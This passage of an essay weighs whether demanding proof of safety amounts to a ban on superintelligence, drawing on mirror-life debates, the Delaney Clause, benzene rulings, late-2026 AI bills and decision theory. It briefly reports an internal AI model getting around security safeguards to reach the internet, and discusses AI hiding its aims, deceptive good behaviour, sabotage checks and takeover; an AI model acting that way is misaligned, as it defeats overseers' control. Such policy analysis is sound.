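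They therefore oppose creating mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence emerges" that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build one. They also oppose creating mirror bacteria engineered to need an artificial nutrient, because someone else could later remove that dependence. The group asked funders not to pay for such work, but did not ask for new limits on most research into single mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

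Anyone would probably struggle to produce the evidence soon, because the obvious experiment is to make a mirror bacterium, which the condition forbids. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, suggest indirect tests, such as growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients and testing which immune defences depend on molecular shape. Good results would make the danger look smaller. But they also argue that nobody could remove an established mirror bacterium from the environment, and that laboratories have accidents. One study found about 70 cases worldwide between 1975 and 2016 in which people caused an exposure to a high-risk pathogen, mostly by accident. Cooper signed the 2024 warning and Sweere works for a fund set up to address the risk, so their assessment is not neutral.

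David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disagrees with the warning. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater danger. Cooper and Sweere agree that some antibiotics should work, but say that these drugs usually need help from the patient's immune system and that nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them. Other scientists doubt that anyone could build a mirror organism soon, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

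The call has nevertheless won wide support. In February 2025 nearly 100 experts signed a similar statement at a meeting named after Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that a German biosafety commission supported the main findings of the 2024 analysis. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some American funders now refuse to support mirror life. The brief *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international "red lines" well before the technology is ready. According to BBC Science Focus, no group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism in July 2026, although the EU, the US and China had funded such projects, some as recently as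 2019. A ban under the Biological Weapons Convention was still only an idea.

Scientists have in effect accepted a ban that would be lifted only on evidence that may never arrive. The ban was easier to accept because they expected to lose little. Adamala's group thought mirror bacteria had few foreseeable benefits, and that chemists could make the useful molecules in other ways. Agreement is weaker where a restriction would mean giving up more. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. At a workshop held by the US National Academies, one suggestion was to treat the mirror ribosome as a red line, while another view was that it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk.

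### Whether AI has what the physicists had

Physicists ruled out a global catastrophe well enough to proceed with the first nuclear test, which some feared would ignite the atmosphere, and with the LHC, which some feared would destroy the Earth. Optimists therefore can't say that this has never been done. The physicists convinced most people who understood their arguments, though they did not achieve certainty. AI developers would find it much harder to do the same.

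The physicists had to rule out one outcome with a simple mechanism. Showing that hot air loses energy faster than it gains it was nearly enough to show that the atmosphere would not burn. A total loss is also one outcome, but AI could cause it in many ways, and a developer would need an argument that covered them all. The developer of a weak AI system may be able to argue that it lacks the abilities any of these ways would require. That argument is not available for a superintelligence, which has those abilities by definition.

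The physicists also had well-tested theories of how matter and energy behave. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a system will have after training, or how it will act in a situation unlike any it has encountered. Biologists studying mirror bacteria are in between, since they know a good deal about how mirror molecules behave but much less about how a whole organism would spread through an ecosystem.

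The LHC had a particularly good natural precedent, because many cosmic rays have more energy than anything the machine produces. The available precedents for superintelligence are all less capable than it would be. Inferring how stronger AI systems will behave from observations of today's is like inferring the safety of a new collider from the record of less powerful ones. The closest natural case is perhaps the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals, and Nielsen notes that people wiped out many species without malice, simply because it was convenient. Optimists can reply that developers train AI to be useful to people, whereas nobody trained humans to be useful to those species.

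The stated risks are also very different. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and accepts that they have to come from expert judgement. The chance that an argument is flawed can make a large difference to a low estimate but makes little difference to a high one. If Ball allowed a 1 percent chance that the reasoning behind his 0.01 percent estimate for an AI takeover was flawed, and a 90 percent risk in that case (roughly Tegmark's figure), the formula would give about 0.9 percent, about ninety times his estimate. Ball could answer that his number was an overall judgement that already included the chance that he was wrong. He would then have to be at least 99.98 percent sure that Tegmark's figure is wrong.

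## Whether a condition that cannot be met is a ban

Few of the biologists who oppose creating mirror bacteria would object to calling their demand for evidence a ban. Premise 3 is the same claim about AI, that a condition nobody can meet is a ban. Whether this is right depends on why the condition can't be met and how much it forbids while it is unmet.

### Why nobody can meet it

Some conditions are impossible to meet even in principle. No amount of research will produce a footbridge that nothing could bring down, so a town council that insists on one is in effect banning the bridge. Premise 3 is plainly true of such conditions. Yampolskiy thinks safe superintelligence is impossible in principle, and he calls for a permanent ban.

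Other conditions are impossible to meet only because people don't yet know how. Suppose a city in 1840 had forbidden surgeons to operate unless the patient felt no pain. Surgery there would have stopped, because surgeons did not know how to prevent the pain. In 1846 the Boston dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether on a surgical patient, and surgeons elsewhere soon copied him. The rule would have been a moratorium of about six years, though nobody in 1840 could have predicted that. It helped that people could learn what ether did without operating on anyone, since some already inhaled it at parties.

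Even a condition that can be met may take so long to meet that it is effectively a ban. If researchers have, to take an invented figure, a 5 percent chance each year of finding out how to meet it, the average wait is twenty years, and there is a 36 percent chance of a longer wait. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the average wait is a thousand years, and hardly anyone alive at the start would notice any difference from a ban.

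A condition can also be expensive but possible to meet. A company that spends $2 billion on a model can afford a $50 million safety test, but a start-up with $10 million can't (these figures are invented too). The test effectively bans the start-up but not its large competitor. That is a reasonable complaint about competition, and Wildavsky made it about small firms, but it doesn't show that the test is impossible to pass.

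Most pessimists place superintelligence in the middle group. Yudkowsky's guess about what people could do with a textbook from the future makes sense only if the problem has a solution that nobody has found yet. For them, the practical advantage of a condition over a plain ban is that it gives companies a reason to pay for the missing research. A company that produces the evidence can go ahead, whereas lifting a plain ban takes a new political decision. But companies will pay only if they expect the regulator to accept the evidence.

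### How much a safety condition would forbid

In an online exchange about AI regulation, one participant suggested that developers should have to show beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe, and thought this was different from a ban. Another replied that the obvious reading was a ban on all AI development, because nobody knows what a proof of a model's safety would look like. The second participant added that such a rule would make sense if people knew that some types of model were safe and wanted developers to stick to those. If officials enforced the rule more loosely, they would probably end up testing something else, and might demand a six-thousand-page document that only companies with compliance departments could write, or a guarantee that the model never produces a racial slur.

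This is a better argument for premise 3 than the usual one, because it does not depend on anyone demanding certainty. Courts convict people beyond reasonable doubt without being certain. But in the reply, "safe" covers every kind of harm. If the condition concerns only total loss, the maker of a chess program or a spam filter can meet it today, and the rule forbids only systems capable enough that total loss is a serious possibility.

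The same confusion arose over the Statement on Superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi Mowshowitz answered that it leaves ordinary AI alone and covers only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. He added that its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own forecasts the prohibition would change little in that time. That point was fair in October 2025 but is weaker in late 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies are themselves asking for limits on their most capable systems.

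Ball worried that no law could correctly separate the systems to ban from those to allow. In Shapira's transcript, he imagined a system that has largely solved mathematics, does a century of science in five or ten years, and writes better code and legal arguments than any of the debaters. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the risks Tegmark feared. A ban on superintelligence would forbid it under many statutory definitions.

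Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept and apply only to systems that credible experts think could cause them. A company that can't make a convincing case that its system won't overthrow the US government would be told, "Come back when you can." Tegmark's general answer to the charge that he wants to stop AI is that controllable tools would stay legal under this approach.

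He illustrated this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies, but it harmed roughly ten thousand worldwide and very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, would not approve it on the evidence the manufacturer supplied. The true history supports his argument better. The FDA's refusal kept the drug off the American market for decades, until a company made a better case for a different use. In 1998 the agency approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it.

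Regulators can separate the uses of a drug because a doctor prescribes it for one illness at a time. A general AI model is harder to confine to one use. Ball still prefers to regulate uses, and has pointed out that public health officials inspect the restaurant that serves a sandwich but not the computers it uses to order ham. Regulating uses works well for harms that arise from a particular use, but it would do little against a system that acts on its own, for a purpose nobody gave it.

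### Ball's circularity argument

Ball's second argument applies even if the law draws the line in the right place. He said that nobody can work out by speculation whether superintelligence is safe, and that researchers have to build it, or at least big parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. If the law forbids them to build it until they know it is safe, they can never find out, and the prohibition becomes permanent. Governments could license one group to do the research, but Ball thought this would create a monopoly, perhaps a global cartel of governments, which might itself be dangerous.

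Drug regulators have the same problem, because nobody can learn what a drug does to people without giving it to people. The FDA forbids companies to sell an unapproved drug but lets them test it in stages, first on animals, then usually on a few dozen volunteers, and then on larger groups of patients, as long as the results at each stage justify the next. An "FDA for AI" could likewise let developers build slightly stronger systems, with tests before each step. The Statement on Superintelligence is harder to reconcile with this approach, because it calls for a prohibition on development and not just on release.

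Staged testing also depends on the experiment itself being reasonably safe. An untested drug does nothing while it is in storage, but an AI system can do damage before anyone releases it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

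The risks of each step also add up. If developers take ten steps to superintelligence, and each has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic surprise that earlier tests missed, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. To keep the total risk below one in a thousand, they would have to keep each step's risk to about one in ten thousand. The last steps would probably be the most dangerous, since Yudkowsky's worry about deceptive good behaviour applies mainly to highly capable systems.

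Developers can make testing easier by restricting what they build. An engineer in another online discussion suggested freezing a model after training, giving it no memory between tasks, and mixing real tasks with identical-looking test tasks so that it can't tell when sabotage would succeed. He would then add layers of checks. If a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of its answers and a check misses 20 percent of those, only 2 percent get through, and more checks can lower that further. His arithmetic assumes the checks fail independently, which is doubtful if they are copies of the same model. His opponent accepted the method for tasks where people can list what might go wrong, but said nobody can make such a list for a fully general system.

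These arguments show that premise 3 is about half right. A safety condition would not stop developers from building restricted tools, because they can produce evidence that those tools are safe. It could amount to an indefinite ban on superintelligence, and staged testing would end that ban only if each stage were safe and provided enough evidence about the next one.

### The Delaney Clause

American food law has contained a zero-risk rule since 1958, so there is a long record of what such a rule forbids in practice. That year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new food additive was safe before they sold it. The FDA took this to mean a "reasonable certainty of no harm", and nobody has ever read that phrase as zero risk, according to Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985). But Congress also adopted a clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York,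 that bars the FDA from approving any additive that tests have found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the danger. Congress added a similar clause to the law on food colourings in 1960.

The Delaney Clause sets a strict limit on risk but a fairly lenient standard of proof. Once a suitable test finds that an additive causes cancer, the additive is banned even if the manufacturer shows that the danger to people is negligible. But the manufacturer never has to rule out every way in which an additive might cause cancer, so thousands of additives have passed. A comparable rule for AI would forbid any model that testers had caught attempting a specified harm, even once in a million trials, and allow all others. Yampolskiy would consider such a rule far too weak.

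The clause's best-known target was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that Americans had used since the early 1900s. On 9 March 1977 the FDA announced that a Canadian study had confirmed that saccharin causes cancer in rats, and that the agency therefore had to ban it from food. *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill 1978) describes public disbelief and demands in Congress to change the law. The rats had eaten doses that a person could match only by drinking hundreds of cans of diet soda a day, and the FDA had already banned the main alternative, cyclamate. The ban that the clause seemed to require never took effect, because too many people wanted saccharin. Congress suspended it before the end of the year and required a warning label. It kept renewing the suspension while scientists worked out that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a process that does not seem to occur in people,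 and in 2000 it dropped the label too.

The clause became stricter over time although its wording stayed the same. In the 1950s chemists typically measured traces in food in parts per million, and later instruments could find parts per billion or less. Food that had counted as free of a chemical could therefore become illegal without changing. For example, the version of the clause for animal drugs let farmers give their animals a drug that causes cancer if an approved test found no residue in the meat. In 1995 government lawyers concluded that once a test found a residue, the FDA could not call it "no residue" even if the amount posed no significant risk.

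A tolerable-risk limit doesn't tighten as testing improves. If the limit is one death in a million, better instruments only help the regulator judge more accurately which products meet it. Under a zero-risk rule, more products fail each time testing improves, so companies have a reason not to look hard for risks. That would be a serious defect in a rule for AI, because much of what is known about dangerous behaviour in AI systems comes from developers who went looking for it.

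Officials tried several times to add an exception for trivial risks. The FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics after estimating that one would cause cancer in at most one person in 19 billion and the other in at most one in nine million. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals in 1987 because the clause for colourings allowed no such exception.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ran into the same problem with pesticides. A pesticide residue that was legal on a raw crop was also legal in food made from it, unless processing had made the residue more concentrated. In that case it counted as an additive and the Delaney Clause applied. LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly*, a summary of the court case that followed, names four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) whose residues rose above the permitted level when grapes were dried into raisins or crops were pressed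 for oil. The EPA had found in 1988 that all four cause cancer, but wanted to keep allowing them because the risk was small. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not, because the clause made no exception for small risks.

Oddly, this meant the same residue could be legal on a grape and illegal in a raisin. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, from the environmental campaign group EWG, estimates that the clause applied to only perhaps 80 of the 8,000 uses of pesticides on food. In 1996 Congress took pesticides out of the clause and set a single standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" for raw and processed food. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* predicted that the change would make food safer overall and keep favourite fruits and vegetables in the shops, though at higher prices.

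The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in some sweets and cocktail cherries, because two studies had found cancer in male rats at high doses. The agency also said that the dye causes these tumours through a hormonal process specific to rats, and that the evidence did not show that eating it endangered people. It gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to remove the dye. Under a benefit-risk standard, the FDA might have reached the same decision, since a colouring has little benefit, but it would have had to give a different reason.

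In nearly seventy years, a zero-risk rule has removed particular substances without shutting down the food industry. Manufacturers could replace Red No. 3 with another dye, and when they had no good replacement for saccharin, Congress blocked the proposed ban. Pessimists can cite this as evidence that a strict condition need not end a whole technology. The evidence supports them on narrow AI tools, because a developer whose model fails can train another. But if every possible superintelligence fails for the same reason, developers would have no substitute.

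### Who had to prove what about benzene

The Supreme Court's 1980 decision on benzene reached the opposite result, in large part because Congress had worded the two laws differently. The Delaney Clause names cancer and leaves the FDA no choice once a test finds that an additive causes it. The workplace law required only "safe" employment, which left Justice Stevens room to read it as covering only significant risks. He made OSHA prove that such a risk was more likely than not at the old limit, but he did not require anything close to scientific certainty and let the agency make cautious assumptions.

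In 1987 OSHA issued a new benzene rule, supported by estimates of how many workers would otherwise die of leukaemia. It set the limit at one part per million, the same limit it had tried to set in the 1970s. The burden of proof had not changed the final limit, but it had delayed it by most of a decade, during which employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much benzene. When evidence takes a long time to gather, the side that does not have to produce it gets its way in the meantime.

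### The proposals of late 2026

The companies building the most capable AI systems have now proposed conditions of their own. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for a law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and writes that nobody can reduce risks to precisely zero but that the right choices can make them "very small", which is a tolerable-risk standard with no numerical limit.

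The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do in banks.

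In September Amodei suggested slowing frontier AI development either by capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or by blocking any model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers the second. A cap on computing power applies whatever evidence of safety a company has, so above the cap it works like a ban. A capability threshold is a condition that a company can meet by making its model safer.

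Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train, because the agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent. The developer would therefore bear most of the burden of proof, since it has to supply the evidence and can lose merely because the safeguards are too weak. The agency would bear some of the burden too. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined administrative process so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secret.

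Another part of the plan would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but would not require it to prove anything. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. The wait gives a company's safety staff time to find problems, but once it ends, the company may go ahead whatever it has learned about the model.

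The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI needs six more generations of self-improvement to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while the waits in the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, which would still be a delay and not a test of safety.

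David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, attacked the plan from the opposite side. VandeHei and Allen report that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were using regulation to keep out small ones. He said that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models businesses now use. This objection is about expense, not impossibility, and much of it doesn't apply if the law covers only companies at the frontier. It would be stronger if legislators extended the law to small models that anyone can download and modify, which some safety advocates might want because they have long warned about such models.

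Sacks has said that developers are responsible for ensuring safety, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If no law requires them to show anything beforehand, the burden of proof falls on whoever suffers harm and sues. Amodei wants to keep such lawsuits alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that lawsuits alone are not enough. Tegmark had earlier asked Ball whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case and said that extreme risks are a classic reason for governments to act in advance.

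OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. But Parekh points out that the proposal gives the government no role and includes no means of enforcement. In practice, a company would decide whether its own proof was good enough.

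Anthropic had earlier circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft treats the burden of proof very differently from Amodei's plan. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a separate passage, on overriding state laws, because its wording was imprecise.

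Anthropic's public framework from June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have developers publish test results and regular risk reports and bring in an independent evaluator. A law that combined those duties with the draft's court test would split the burden of proof. Developers would produce most of the evidence, but the government would lose if the evidence fell short.

This is about as far from a ban as a safety law can be while still allowing the government to stop a model. It would work best against a danger that testers can demonstrate, such as a model that reliably helps people make a biological weapon. But officials would have nothing to show the court if the danger were the one pessimists fear most, a system that hides its aims until it is too late to stop it. Because the danger must be "imminent", officials might also lose even if they were convinced that a model would cause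 a catastrophe in five years. OSHA needed seven years to meet a milder burden for benzene, even though doctors could count the chemical's victims.

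## The reply that AI's possible losses have no limit

The seven-year delay over benzene may have led to some workers' deaths, but the new rule could still protect most of the workforce. The pessimists' main reply to the optimists is that a total loss would leave nobody for a later rule to protect, so an AI system that could cause one should have to meet a stricter standard than a bridge or a drug.

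Tegmark made this reply in his debate with Ball. In Shapira's transcript, he agrees that people did well to invent cars first and add seatbelts and speed limits after some drivers had died. But technology keeps getting more powerful, he says, and at some point learning from mistakes becomes a bad strategy. He says hydrogen bombs are past that point, which is why supermarkets may not sell them. He considers superintelligence even more dangerous, because a nuclear war that starved 99 percent of Americans would still leave about three million alive.

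### The break-even rule

A little arithmetic makes the reply more precise. Suppose that going ahead with a technology brings a gain *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it does not, and that the probability of the loss is *p*. The expected value of going ahead is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

and this is above zero only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the loss is as large as the gain, the permitted risk is one half. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the permitted risk is one in 1,001, or just under 0.1 percent. It keeps falling as *L* grows, and if *L* has no limit, no risk above zero is small enough. The pessimist then reaches the no-failure standard by weighing benefits against harms, the method Wildavsky recommended instead of that standard.

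The same rule sets an easy standard for bridges. The footbridge in the earlier example saves 0.05 lives a year by taking people off a dangerous road, and a collapse would kill thirty. Its break-even risk is 0.05 divided by 30.05, or about one collapse in 600 years. This greatly weakens the optimists' reductio, because a pessimist can apply one rule to everything and still approve the bridge.

But the permitted risk falls to zero only if *B* stays fixed while *L* grows. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. If AI might prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen, the possible gain is as large as the possible loss, and making both enormous does not lower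 the permitted risk.

### Small risks taken many times

The break-even rule concerns a single decision, but developers release one model after another. If each release carries a 1 percent risk of total loss, the chance of surviving 69 releases is 0.99⁶⁹, or almost exactly one half. Seven companies that each released one such model a year would reach 69 releases in about ten years.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, use repeated exposure in a general argument against risking ruin. Their model is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the game. Anyone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off, they argue, has just as good a reason to accept the next one, and will eventually be ruined. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

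A small risk of ruin adds up to near certainty only if people keep taking it and it does not shrink fast enough. At a risk of one in ten thousand per round, a figure Taleb and colleagues use as an example, it takes about 6,900 rounds for the chance of survival to fall to one half. If developers start at 1 percent and halve the risk with every release, the total stays below 2 percent however many models they release. Repeated exposure is a good reason to set one limit for a whole series of models instead of a separate limit for each, but it does not show that the limit has to be zero.

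### Ruin as an infinite harm

Taleb and colleagues have another argument that does lead to an acceptable risk of zero. They measure a harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they count it as infinite, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. They write that gains are "necessarily finite", so no gain can make up for it. They conclude that people who propose an action that might ruin everyone should bear the burden of proof, and that the action should not go ahead unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe.

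Critics had already raised the optimists' objection, telling them that nothing is ever totally safe and that anyone who followed their principle would be too frightened to cross the road. They answered that people look before they cross. More importantly, one pedestrian's death does not cause other pedestrians to die, and may even teach them to be careful. They apply the principle only to harms that could spread through a whole system, and weigh other harms against the benefits. On this view, vaccines are acceptable, and so are small quantities of nuclear power, the technology Wildavsky was defending. Genetically modified crops are not, because their genes can spread into wild plants and nobody could then remove them.

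This restriction is the most useful part of the paper for pessimists about AI, since it gives a reason to treat bridges differently. The argument from an infinite sum is much weaker. If a harm is infinite because it is permanent, then a permanent benefit should be infinite too, and people hope that the eradication of smallpox will last forever. Even near-certainty of safety would not be enough, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite harm is still infinitely bad. Doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction, so every option comes out infinitely bad and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

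Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero. They point out that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, so one more of the same kind is nothing to worry about. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide which new technologies resemble those variations, and that decision is largely a judgement about how probable a disaster is.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

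The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) without assuming infinite harm at the start. He asked how much people should give up today to have slightly more in a future that might be disastrous. Extra consumption is worth most to people who have almost nothing, so the answer depends heavily on the probability of the worst futures.

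Suppose economists describe future growth with a bell curve. If they know how wide the curve is, disastrous futures are so improbable that the expected value of extra future consumption is finite. In practice they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it may be larger than they think. Allowing for that gives the curve fatter tails, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets bigger. The value of extra consumption rises faster than this probability falls, so its expected value is infinite, and no finite amount of data changes that.

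To get a usable number, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derived this minimum from the amount people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. His dismal theorem is that the resulting number grows without limit as the value people place on avoiding death grows. If the survival of civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, for example, his formula implies that people should give up about 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth only 100 times a year's consumption, which he considers a rough value for an individual life, the figure is 33 percent. Nobody knows the right multiple for a civilisation, but Weitzman thought it was probably well above 100.

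The climate economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem was correct but rarely applicable, because its conditions exclude a wide range of uncertain situations (*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, 2009). In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gave the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, with no minimum level of consumption, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10 to the power of minus one million. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic and proposed treating the loss of everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

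Nordhaus also checked whether real disasters have tails fat enough for the theorem, using economic data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe collapses were fairly common, and declines of more than half occurred in 1.1 percent of country-years. But the frequency fell quickly enough with size that the infinite result would require people to be about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumed. This is good evidence about wars and slumps but has little bearing on AI, because every country in the data had others that could trade with it and send aid, and a record of past slumps cannot include human extinction. Nordhaus still recommended paying careful attention to extreme events, and gave "robotic enslavement" as one of the more exotic examples.

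Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that he cared more about his basic ideas than about their mathematical form. He had argued in his original article that anyone can remove the infinity by choosing a bound, but that the result is a huge number that depends on the bound, and nobody knows where to set it. In his reply, he added that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of formula for people's welfare. Weitzman is right that choosing a bound can replace a useless infinite answer with a very uncertain finite one. But his reply supports only an unspecified degree of caution, which is not enough to justify a no-failure standard.

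He asked in the article whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and wrote that neither he nor anyone else knew the full answer. He wanted people to decide case by case whether the principle was relevant. His list of possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", though he considered climate change the most pressing.

The list also included biotechnology, and his verdict on modified crops was the opposite of Taleb and colleagues'. He reasoned that genes have already combined in countless ways over millions of years, so an engineered plant is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Taleb and colleagues reply that natural changes start small and die out locally if they are harmful, whereas a company can plant a new crop across a continent within a few years. Both sides accept that some losses are too large for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but they disagree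 about whether to grow modified crops. Optimists and pessimists about AI could likewise accept this principle and still disagree about AI, because the principle doesn't determine which disasters are plausible.

### Gardiner's conditions

Some philosophers defend caution without assigning any size to the loss. They use a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is absurd if applied to every decision. A person could never fly to a wedding, because the worst outcome of flying is death in a crash and the worst outcome of staying at home seems milder.

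In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

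Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to bridges, because engineers have usable probabilities. Superintelligence fits the condition about missing probabilities rather well, since Ball's and Tegmark's estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000, and few people would call extinction acceptable. Optimists would mainly deny that superintelligence meets the condition about gains, because a patient with a fatal disease that AI might help to cure cares a great deal about the difference between a good future and a merely safe one. Many would also deny that an AI takeover is realistic, and the principle cannot settle that question.

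Some philosophers also criticize the principle. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that it matches people's intuitions, even in the standard environmental cases. It cites various precautionary practices in navigation and denies that any one rule or formula can capture precaution. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions of the precautionary principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A society that refused all such trade-offs would have to close its hospitals if the savings could cut the risk of extinction from two in a billion to one in a billion. Anyone who finds that unreasonable has to give ordinary goods some weight against catastrophic risks, and so needs a risk limit above zero.

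*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that nobody can assign sharp probabilities, and the other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. For AI, the first reason would disappear if researchers learned to estimate the risk reliably, and a regulator could then go back to an ordinary limit. The second would justify keeping the limit stricter than the break-even rule suggests, whatever researchers found.

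### Pascal's mugging

Anyone who accepts that losses can be unlimited is easy to exploit. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a good reason to believe in God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. The victim doesn't believe him, but however low a probability the victim assigns to the story, the stranger can name a number of deaths so large that refusing has a greater expected loss than paying.

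Optimists can say that pessimists about AI do the same thing. They tell a story about a machine that kills everyone, with stakes so high that listeners feel they must act however unlikely the story is. The charge is fair against anyone who counts the loss as infinite, because that person would have to act even if the chance of disaster were 10⁻²⁰. A rival could also tell the opposite story, in which only superintelligence can save humanity from some worse fate, and the listener would have no way to choose between the two.

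One answer is that extinction would be an enormous but finite loss. Weitzman roughly values a life at 100 times a person's yearly consumption. If everyone's life has that value, the loss to people now alive would equal 100 years of world consumption. Suppose the world consumes about $100 trillion a year. Nordhaus's asteroid defence costs a tenth of that, or $10 trillion, so for someone who counts only people now alive, it is worth buying if the chance of a collision is above one in 1,000. For someone who also counts the next thousand generations, each as large as the present one, the threshold is about one in a million. Neither person should buy the defence if the chance is 10⁻²⁰, and neither should give the mugger money for the same reason.

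Pessimists who give this answer must replace the no-failure standard with a tolerable-risk standard that has a strict limit. That limit depends heavily on how much weight future generations get. Someone who cares only about people now alive can accept a risk roughly a thousand times larger than someone who gives equal weight to a thousand generations of descendants. Because this disagreement is about ethics, testing an AI system will not resolve it.

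Pessimists can also answer that the probability isn't tiny. Even Ball's estimate of 0.01 percent implies 800,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, and governments routinely spend money to prevent far fewer. Taking a risk of that size seriously doesn't require exotic decision theory. To maintain that the argument is a Pascal's mugging, optimists would have to argue that the chance of a total loss is many orders of magnitude below Ball's figure.

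The charge does not apply to pessimists who think disaster is likely, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. At a 95 percent chance of disaster, the break-even rule permits going ahead only if the gain is at least 19 times the loss. Someone who believes that figure can reject superintelligence even if the loss from extinction is no greater than the gain from the good outcome. This argument does not depend on unlimited losses, so optimists have to dispute the probability.

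### The limits that people have proposed

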